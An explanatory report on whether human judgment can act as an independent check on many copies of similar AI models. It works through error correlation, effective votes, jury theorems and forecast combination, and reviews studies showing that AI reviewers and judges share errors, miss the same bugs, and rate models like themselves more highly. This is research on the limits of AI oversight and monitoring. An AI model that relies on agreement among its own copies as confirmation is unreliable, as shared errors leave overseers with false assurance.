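# Human judgment as an independent check on populations of similar AI systems

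## The question and the ideas it rests on

A developer can train one AI model and run many copies of it at once, each on its own task. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* coordinates up to 300 such agents on a single job. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a swarm of agents running on OpenAI's models worked on a web browser for a week without human help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that if current trends continue, a small number of similar models will probably power many AI agents. Such agents may make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. The question is whether people, who may make different mistakes and have different ideas, could act as an independent check on them.

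If a thousand copies of one model review a change to a program and all approve it, their agreement may be worth little more than one approval. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review 90 patches (small changes to existing code) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At high effort, the model approved 25 of the 55 wrong patches and 33 of the 35 correct ones. The researchers then repeated 20 of the reviews, and no verdict changed.

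Suppose one in six patches is wrong, roughly the share for Django. Before any review, a patch has an 83% chance of being correct. One approval raises that to 91%. Ten approvals from reviewers with the same error rates but unrelated errors would raise it above 99.9%. But if copies of one reviewer always give the same verdict on a patch, further approvals add nothing and the figure stays at 91%. Real copies may vary a little, since 20 repeats cannot rule out a change of verdict in up to about 16% of cases. The error rate is also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks.

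### Terms

A *base model* is a trained model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, that developers can run as many copies or fine-tune (train further for a particular job) into new versions. A *copy* is one running instance of a base model. It may have its own prompt, memory and task, such as looking only for security holes. A *lineage* is a family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, that descend from one developer's training data, methods and base models.

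A *monoculture* is a population of decision-makers that rely on the same or very similar models. A network of hospitals that all use the same program to read scans would be a monoculture, no matter how many hospitals it had.

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. Researchers write it as φ when they score each answer only as right or wrong. For example, two doctors might see the same hundred patients and each misdiagnose ten. If they misdiagnose the same ten, φ is 1. If they both misdiagnose only one of the same patients, φ is 0, because chance alone would produce that much overlap. Errors with a low correlation are *decorrelated*, even if the correlation is not zero.

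Models from the same family tend to make more similar errors than models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families for AI judges of product data. The correlation can be much higher between copies of a single model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured φ = 0.916 between two copies of a small Mistral model. In the paper's main design, the first copy handed its work to the second, so some of that correlation probably comes from mistakes the second copy inherited. Two copies both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did, but even a pair of models from different vendors both failed on 79%.

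A *panel* is a group of judges, human or AI, whose answers are combined, such as three radiologists who vote on a scan. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. If a program is right 90% of the time and a doctor 85%, a joint score of 93% shows complementarity, but 88% does not, because it improves on the doctor's score and falls short of the program's.

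### Random error and shared error

A language model builds its answer by drawing at random from likely continuations, so two copies given the same question can answer differently. Mistakes that vary in this way are random error, and averaging or voting over many copies reduces them. Shared error comes from what the copies have in common and recurs in every run, so averaging doesn't remove it. Similarly, if a thermometer reads two degrees high, the average of a thousand readings will be precise but still two degrees too high.

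*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated these kinds of error by drawing 15 extra answers to each question a model had got wrong. An error counted as self-consistent if every answer meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise. Across several sizes of the Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Those models are now old and small, but a recent experiment with much stronger ones found a similar pattern.

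That experiment, from Beaumaster and Schrater's *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and a language model had to work out which one a player followed from a transcript of the opening rounds. The table gives the results for players who had received at least one hint, since the hints a player received were the only evidence of their convention.

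| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent | Three copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 independent observers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 independent observers |

The better model made about a third as many mistakes as the weaker one, but its three copies failed together more than half as often as the weaker model's. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three samples misread the same player 78% of the time. More thinking did not help either. At maximum effort, the model used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text it generates), and three copies were worth 1.10 independent observers.

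Beaumaster and Schrater found that most of this association came from difficulty, since some players were hard for every model to read. A further part was specific to the model, and it was largest for Opus 5.5. Mixing different models removed only the model-specific part. Difficulty matters for human reviewers too, because a person may think differently from the models but still find the same questions hard.

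Judges can also share an error because they share their evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a company will default. In one group, the analysts have separately examined the company's accounts, bank payments and suppliers. In the other, they have written three different arguments from one credit-rating report. The votes are identical, but the second group relies on only one source. Bara tested the effect by having AI agents write more and more reports on the same evidence, then combining the reports as if they were independent. The estimate's margin of error contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32 reports. A human who read the same faulty document as the AI systems could be misled by it too.

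Statisticians express the loss as an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would give as much information as the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges had 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

### Monoculture before language models

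The concern about monoculture comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field planted with one crop. Computer security researchers had long used that comparison when Kleinberg and Raghavan applied it to hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and showed that it can do harm even without a shock comparable to a pathogen.

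Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the first firm takes the top name and the second takes the next name on the same list, with the same errors. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would have an independent ranking of the candidates. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice of either is better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

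Under those assumptions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people in total if both kept their human evaluators. A perfect algorithm would not cause this harm, because the firms would hire the two best candidates.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea from identical systems to similar ones. They hypothesized that systems which share components, such as training data or a base model, tend to fail the same people. Every employer might then reject the same job applicant because their software had the same flaw. To test this, they divided how often every system failed the same person by how often that would happen by chance. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets. Sharing a base model gave mixed results, which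 depended on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Not all later theory predicts serious harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

Software engineers call their version of this problem common-mode failure, in which two components fail on the same inputs because they rest on the same interpretation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the term to AI agents that write both a program and its tests. An agent that has misunderstood the request can write the same mistake into both, so the wrong program passes the tests that were supposed to show that it works.

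### What people might supply

People might offer a population of similar AI systems three services. One is independent judgment on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a patch is correct. It succeeds if the combined human and AI verdict is right more often than the AI verdict alone.

Another is generating new ideas, where there may be no right answer and the value depends on how varied the suggestions are. A person whose average idea is worse than a model's could still be useful by proposing something that no copy of the model would have.

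People might also detect errors that every copy misses. Unlike in voting, a single objection can be enough if others can check it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed a function that used the wrong method of interpolation (estimating values between known points). In all five runs, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct. A sixth run would probably have helped little, but one person who knew which method the job required could have identified the error. Claude caught bugs of a more ordinary kind in every run, so the need for such a person depends heavily on the kind of error.

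Scientific peer review involves all three services. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Paired criticisms from two AI reviewers running on different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together missed about four in ten of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. The format explains some of this, because each AI review could contain at most five points while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The AI reviewers also added to the human reviews, as 26% of their criticisms were ones no human had raised.

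### Four conditions

The case for human judgment as a check depends on four conditions, and they are the standard for judging the evidence:

1. Human errors differ from AI errors.
2. People are accurate enough to help.
3. Someone can recognise correct human dissent and use it.
4. Nothing cheaper supplies the same independence.

People can be a useful check on AI systems even if they make some of the same errors. People also share errors with each other. In three datasets of image labels, judgments of emotion and forecasts, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as independent judges would be. The value of a human check on AI depends on how often people are right on the questions that the copies get wrong.

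Human judgment is useful as a check only if it is accurate as well as different from the models'. Someone who answers by tossing a coin makes errors that correlate with nobody else's, but contributes no information. People also need to be more accurate as models improve, because a growing share of disagreements will be the person's mistake. In the peer-review study, the scientists gave full marks for correctness, significance and evidence to 60% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed, and to 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer.

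In a simple majority vote, one person voting against a thousand copies cannot change the result, even if that person is right. Giving that person more weight helps only if there is some way to tell justified objections from mistaken ones. Agreement among the copies is a poor guide because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out, a shared failure in a monoculture looks like successful confirmation. Relatedly, Bara proved that one cannot in general tell from the content of reports whether their agreement is independent, so whoever combines them needs to know where they came from.

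People are also slower and more expensive than the alternatives. A model of another lineage, a test that runs the code, a program that checks proofs or a physical measurement might supply the same independence for less. The evidence on whether other models can do so is mixed. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one Qwen model kept repeating the same wrong answer, and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its main panel of ten AI judges provided only as much information as 3.51 independent judges would, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors.

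## What probability theory says an independent opinion is worth

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about juries that many arguments for large panels still rely on. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (leaving ties aside), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a group of three is right 65% of the time, a group of nine 73% and a group of 101 about 98%.

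The independence assumption can fail even when members vote in secret and never talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that they may still have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room. Whatever misleads one of them will then tend to mislead the others. This is also true of copies of one AI model, even if no copy has access to another's answer.

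*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how much shared evidence can limit a jury's accuracy. In the model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence, which they all share. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, every juror sees the hair. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence would mislead even an ideal interpreter one time in ten, no jury of any size can be right more than 90% of the time.

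On some questions, voting makes accuracy worse. Suppose each copy of a model is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 40% of the time on a type that its training has led it to misread. A majority vote of 101 copies would almost always be right on the ordinary questions but only about 2% of the time on the others, because voting removes most of the random variation that lets a single copy sometimes answer them correctly. Large groups can still be more reliable overall if their members face favourable questions more often than misleading ones. But according to a later theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, their accuracy then levels off at roughly the share of questions that are favourable. To be useful, a human check would have to improve accuracy on the remaining questions.

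### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes puts a figure on this loss. Suppose *k* judges each estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. To get the variance of the judges' average, one adds up *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by *k*²:

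variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

The average of *n* fully independent judges would have variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, *n* equals *k*. If ρ is 1, *n* is 1 for a panel of any size. In between, *n* rises with *k* but never passes 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

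When opinions are even weakly correlated, a large crowd is worth far fewer independent opinions than it has members. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Francis Galton found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. If those guesses had correlated at just 0.1, they would have been worth fewer than ten independent ones.

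The formula also applies to answers that are either right or wrong, with φ in place of ρ. It then describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, but this doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right.

The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* made errors with a mean correlation of 0.391, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding a tenth similar judge would raise the total to 2.21, and adding more could never raise it above 2.56.

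Now suppose the tenth judge is a person who is as accurate as each AI but whose errors correlate with theirs at only 0.2. With all ten judges weighted equally, the panel is worth about 2.40 votes, so the person adds more than six times as much as another AI would. Raising the person's weight from 10% to the best value, about 24%, increases the total to 2.53. Even with an unlimited number of AI judges, which together are worth 2.56 votes, adding one such person would raise the total to 2.82.

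The more alike the copies are, the more a person can add. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth 1.11 independent observers in their card game. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.85 between copies. At that correlation, an unlimited number of copies would be worth less than 1.2 independent observers. Adding one equally accurate person whose correlation with the copies was 0.2 would raise the total to about 1.8.

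### When the person is less accurate

These examples overstate the accuracy of the person, who will often be less accurate than the AI. The mathematics for that case goes back to Bates and Granger, who worked out in 1969 how best to combine two forecasts. Let the AI's typical error (its standard deviation) be 1 and the person's be *s*, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero across questions, though every copy of the AI may still be wrong in the same direction on any one question.

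If the person gets weight *w* and the AI gets 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*s*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*s*

This is lowest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

*w* = (1 − ρ*s*) / (1 + *s*² − 2ρ*s*)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it cannot be negative. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the numerator, and the person's estimate should get a positive weight only if ρ is less than 1/*s*. If the person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, ρ must be below 0.5, and if they are four times as large, it must be below 0.25.

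The table compares four people. The AI's squared error on its own is 1 in every row.

| Person's error size (*s*) | Correlation (ρ) | Best weight for the person | Squared error at that weight | Squared error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.3 | none | 1.00 | 4.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25.25 |

An equally accurate person cuts the squared error by 35%. When the person's errors are twice as large, the gain shrinks to about 4%, and at four times as large it disappears. Strictly, the formula gives the person in the third row a weight of about −0.01, because the person's errors tend to go in the same direction as the AI's and are much larger, so subtracting a small fraction of the person's estimate would help very slightly. Forecasters usually set such weights to zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in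 *Too similar to combine?*, argue that doing so has merits but is not optimal. In the last row, the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, yet the best use of that person's estimates cuts the squared error by only 1%.

The last column matters in practice because organisations have to estimate *s* and ρ from past errors, and the estimates can be poor. In forecasting, simple averages often beat weighted averages that should in theory be better, which Wang and colleagues call the forecast combination puzzle. But they also note that inaccurate forecasts can make an average less accurate. At a correlation of 0.3, a simple average of one person and one AI beats the AI alone only if the person's errors are less than about 1.5 times as large as the AI's.

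When there are many copies, the person has to improve on their average. With an unlimited number of copies, only their shared error remains in that average. Its variance equals the correlation between copies (taking one copy's variance as 1), and the person helps only if the person's covariance with the copies is smaller than that. This means *s* must be less than the correlation between copies divided by the correlation between the person and a copy.

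For the AI judges above, that limit is 0.391 / 0.2, or about 2. A person whose errors were three times as large as one judge's could improve on that judge but not on a large panel. But if the copies correlated at 0.85, the limit would be above 4. So a less accurate person is more useful to a population of near-identical copies than to a varied panel of AI systems.

### Pairs of people and image classifiers

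Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived a similar condition for classification, in which each judge picks one of several labels, and tested it on images. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label. The correct label gets a higher score on average than the wrong ones, and the size of that gap measures how well the judge can tell labels apart. Two judges' scores for the same label can be correlated. The researchers call this correlation latent because they have to infer it, at least for people, who give only one label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high, whereas a machine classifier reports a probability for every label. The model uses images with known labels to estimate how reliable each judge is at each level of confidence, then combines the judges' answers on new images.

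Steyvers and colleagues set a harder standard for complementarity than beating each judge alone. The human–machine pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They proved that the accuracy of any pair rises with a single quantity, *r*. Let *a* be a judge's gap in units of the scores' standard deviation, with H for the human and M for the machine. Then:

- for two judges of the same kind, *r*² = 2*a*² / (1 + ρ)
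- for a human and a machine, *r*² = (*a*_H² + *a*_M² − 2ρ*a*_H*a*_M) / (1 − ρ²)

Complementarity occurs exactly when the human–machine pair has a higher value than both the machine–machine and human–human pairs. Greater similarity among machines, or among people, makes this easier because it lowers the value of the corresponding pair. Greater similarity between human and machine makes it harder, as long as their correlation is below the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger. This ratio matches the 1/*s* in the previous derivation.

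For the test, the researchers took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels to make 4,800 images. A total of 145 people gave 28,997 classifications, at least six per image. The models were AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogleNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19, each in four versions with different amounts of retraining on distorted images.

People and machines often failed on different images. On some images, at least four of the five classifiers were right but at most one of six people was, while on others all six people were right but at most one classifier was. For lightly distorted images and lightly retrained classifiers, the latent correlation was around 0.4 for human–machine pairs, around 0.7 for pairs of people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for pairs of machines. Human–machine pairs were generally the most accurate, especially on heavily distorted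 images, although AlexNet was sometimes so weak that a person gained no more from it than from a second person.

The advantage held only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy. The researchers calculated the band from correlations of 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between machines. At those values, a weaker human's gap must be at least 72% of the machine's. If human and machine were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough. Within the band, a person could improve a pair of machines that were each more accurate than the person, and a machine less accurate than people could help a person more than another person would.

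Much of the benefit came from knowing how sure each judge was. With confidence ratings from both judges and a correction for each one's habitual mistakes, mixed pairs correctly labelled 93.3% of the least distorted images and 74.8% of the most distorted ones. Without the ratings or the correction, the figures were 89.5% and 63.6%.

All five classifiers are designs from the 2010s that only labeled images, and current models are far more capable. The algebra still applies to newer systems, but the correlations may differ, and people may no longer be accurate enough to fall within the band. The experiment also used a statistical model to combine the human and AI judgments. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision, the person may rely on the AI at the wrong times and lose the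 potential benefit.

### How many people are worth adding

The correlation of 0.7 between people limits how much a large crowd of them can add to a panel. People share education, culture, eyesight and habits of thought, so the second person's judgment partly repeats the first's. The table starts from the panel of nine AI judges and adds people, using the best possible weights. Each person is as accurate as an AI and correlates with every AI at 0.2. The two right-hand columns give the panel's effective votes for different correlations between people. The values are illustrative because a latent correlation is not quite the same as a correlation between errors.

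| People added | People correlate at 0.4 | People correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited | 3.20 | 2.70 |

At a correlation of 0.7, one person adds about two-thirds of what an unlimited number of people could add, and three people add 86%. At a correlation of 0.4, three people add 61%.

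Research on forecasting shows the same pattern. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Libby and Blashfield reported in 1978 that most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the first two or three forecasts. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found sharply diminishing gains from averaging the predictions of professional economic forecasters.

People's judgments are more alike on some tasks than on others, though. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. These figures may overstate how independent people are, because the study defined the correct answer as the one most of its human annotators chose. If the figures are right, a fourth or fifth person would still be worth paying for on such tasks.

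The choice of people also matters. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, studied groups containing different types of forecaster, where forecasters of the same type make more similar errors than those of different types. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the majority should be the type whose members' errors are least alike, because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones. For a large panel that already contains many copies of a model, this result favours adding people with varied backgrounds over several experts from the same school. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, add that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly in large groups, so more varied forecasts can be worth some loss of accuracy.

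### Can diversity beat ability?

Another argument for diversity is about solving problems rather than averaging opinions. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. In *Making the Difference*, Page explains that the benefit comes from combining people's tools, so one person can make progress where another is stuck.

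In the theorem, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A problem solver is a rule that starts from any solution, moves to one at least as good, and stops. Solvers work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped. Hong and Page assume that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that for every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on from it, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. They also assume that a second copy of a solver stops where the first did.

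The mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrates the proof in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) with six solvers, each available in unlimited copies. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, and a group with all six always reaches the best solution. The best fifty of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck wherever one copy would and do worse than the random fifty.

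Thompson first shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it also needs the assumption that every solution has a different value. Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial, because it assumes that one group always succeeds and the other sometimes fails. Page had suggested that the theorem applies to hiring, but it does not. An employer cannot draw thousands of identical copies of each applicant, and ten people sent to paint a house are unlikely to all paint the same wall.

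That last objection is much weaker for AI. A developer can run thousands of copies of the best available model, so the losing team in the theorem resembles an AI monoculture more than any human workforce. The theorem is still weak evidence for adding people. Copies with different prompts and tasks can divide up the work, which the theorem assumes they can't do. Someone would also have to show that people can make progress where the copies are stuck, because the theorem only assumes that some solver can. Even taken at face value, the result supports adding people to the copies rather than replacing the copies with people, because the winning group includes the best solver.

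Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which did not depend on clones. They gave random values to 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each solver had a list of three step sizes between 1 and 20, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Out of 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better together than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but credits it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve algorithms. When Thompson picked groups to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure, those groups did worse than the median random group.

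The measure was arguably a poor one, because it compares lists position by position and so treats the steps 1, 2, 3 and the steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different. In the lists that Thompson printed, the ten best solvers had only ten different step sizes between them, and three of the ten used the same three steps in different orders. Thompson's sample of ten random solvers had 19 of the 20 possible step sizes. A better explanation may be that the random group won because it had more step sizes to use, which is close to what Page meant by diversity.

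Other critics doubt that the result extends beyond the model. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the problem was and found that the advantage of diverse groups is sensitive to it. They advise against reading such results too broadly. Romaniega (2023) criticizes the political theorist Hélène Landemore for using the theorem in an argument for democracy, which he considers both invalid and unsound. The dispute doesn't undermine the more modest point that copies of one solver get stuck in the same places, and that a different solver helps if it can make progress from there.

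### Averaging opinions and finding errors

Hong and Page's solvers also have the advantage that they all recognise a better solution when they see it. This makes their work very different from voting, because one solver's better solution prevails however many others had settled on a worse one, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture however many mathematicians believed it.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of every 100 questions, they disagree on 23 on average, and the AI is right on 19 of those and the person on 4. Without further information about who is right, the best policy is to side with the AI every time, so the person's vote does not improve accuracy.

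If someone can settle each disagreement, for example by running the code, the final answer is wrong only when the person and the AI are both wrong, which happens on 1% of questions. The person whose vote was worthless has now removed four-fifths of the AI's errors. The result is the same whether one copy of the AI gave the wrong answer or a thousand did.

Correlation still matters. The next table repeats the calculation with an error correlation of 0.3.

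| | Unrelated errors | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong after the best possible vote | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong after a check settles every disagreement | 1% | 3.6% |
| Share of the person's objections that are correct | 17% | 8% |

At that correlation, the person catches only 28% of the AI's errors, and more than nine in ten of the person's objections are mistaken. Any check on these objections therefore has to reject most of the mistaken ones. When the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, a check that upholds every correct objection still does more harm than good if it upholds more than about 21% of the mistaken ones. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit falls to about 8%.

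If people's errors were unrelated, adding a second person to look for the AI's errors would raise the share that somebody catches from 80% to 96%. But the share of the AI's correct answers that attract at least one mistaken objection would rise from 20% to 36%, and with ten people it would reach 89%. Human error-finding is therefore most promising where the effort of checking an objection is small compared with the harm from a wrong answer, as when a failing test exposes a bug. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's inflation before someone has to act on it, so a person's dissent there can count only as much as its weight in the average.

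## Measurements of how alike AI models' mistakes are

φ measures whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. On a question both models get wrong, comparing their answers reveals a disagreement only if the answers differ.

### Copies of one model

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested how much repeated runs of one model differ. They had 28 language models approve or reject 1,557 items: claims to check against evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers that were either true or plausible misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word, and three times at temperature 0.7, where it sometimes picks less likely words. This produced 174,384 votes.

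Errors had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 between runs of the same model, so a majority vote over three runs was hardly better than a single run. These are latent correlations, like those of Steyvers and colleagues, and are higher than φ. If judges are wrong half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.41, and φ is even lower if they are wrong less often.

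A calculation shows why temperature has so little effect on how alike the mistakes of a model's copies are. If a model choosing between two answers gives the wrong one 95% of the time at temperature 1, it will do so 98.5% of the time at 0.7 and 81% of the time at 2. On questions the model gets right 95% of the time at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 lowers its accuracy to 81%. Copies therefore differ mainly on questions where the model was nearly undecided.

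Errors that a model repeats every time it is asked are harder to detect than errors that vary. Tan and colleagues tested a common detection method, which asks a model the same question several times and treats varied answers as a sign of error. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 50%. For errors that varied between samples, the method scored 82% to 92% across four models and two sets of questions. For errors that the model repeated every time, it scored 36% to 54%. A detector trained on the model's internal activity did better, and adding the internal activity of a second model that read the same answer improved it further.

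Rewording the prompt also seems to have little effect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel's 2.18 effective votes became 2.17 with different wording, 2.15 with the labels in reverse order and 2.17 at a temperature of 0.5. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the figure to 1.94. But all nine judges got the same prompt each time, so these tests do not show what happens when copies get different prompts.

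Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took one judge at a time from a large panel of LLM judges and showed it the answer options in a new order, leaving the other judges' answers as they were. Some of the judge's answers changed. But in 86 of 91 comparisons, its errors stayed more closely tied to the other judges' errors than they would have if the same share of its answers had changed at random.

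### Models from different developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

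More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they will choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture adds another 8. Models from different companies may also share an origin. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

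In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and simulated employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor fits for the job, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

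Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so comparing models of different ability requires a correction for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that makes one:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. For two models that are each right only half the time, expected agreement is 33%, and the same 90% agreement gives a similarity of 0.85. CAPA also uses the probability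 that each model assigns to every option, so two models that are both nearly undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups on both of the question sets tested. The researchers also looked at Mamba, an architecture that reads text by updating a running summary, whereas most language models compare each word with the others around it. They found preliminary evidence that switching to such an architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more varied.

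This similarity makes models worse at checking each other. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker one's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes.

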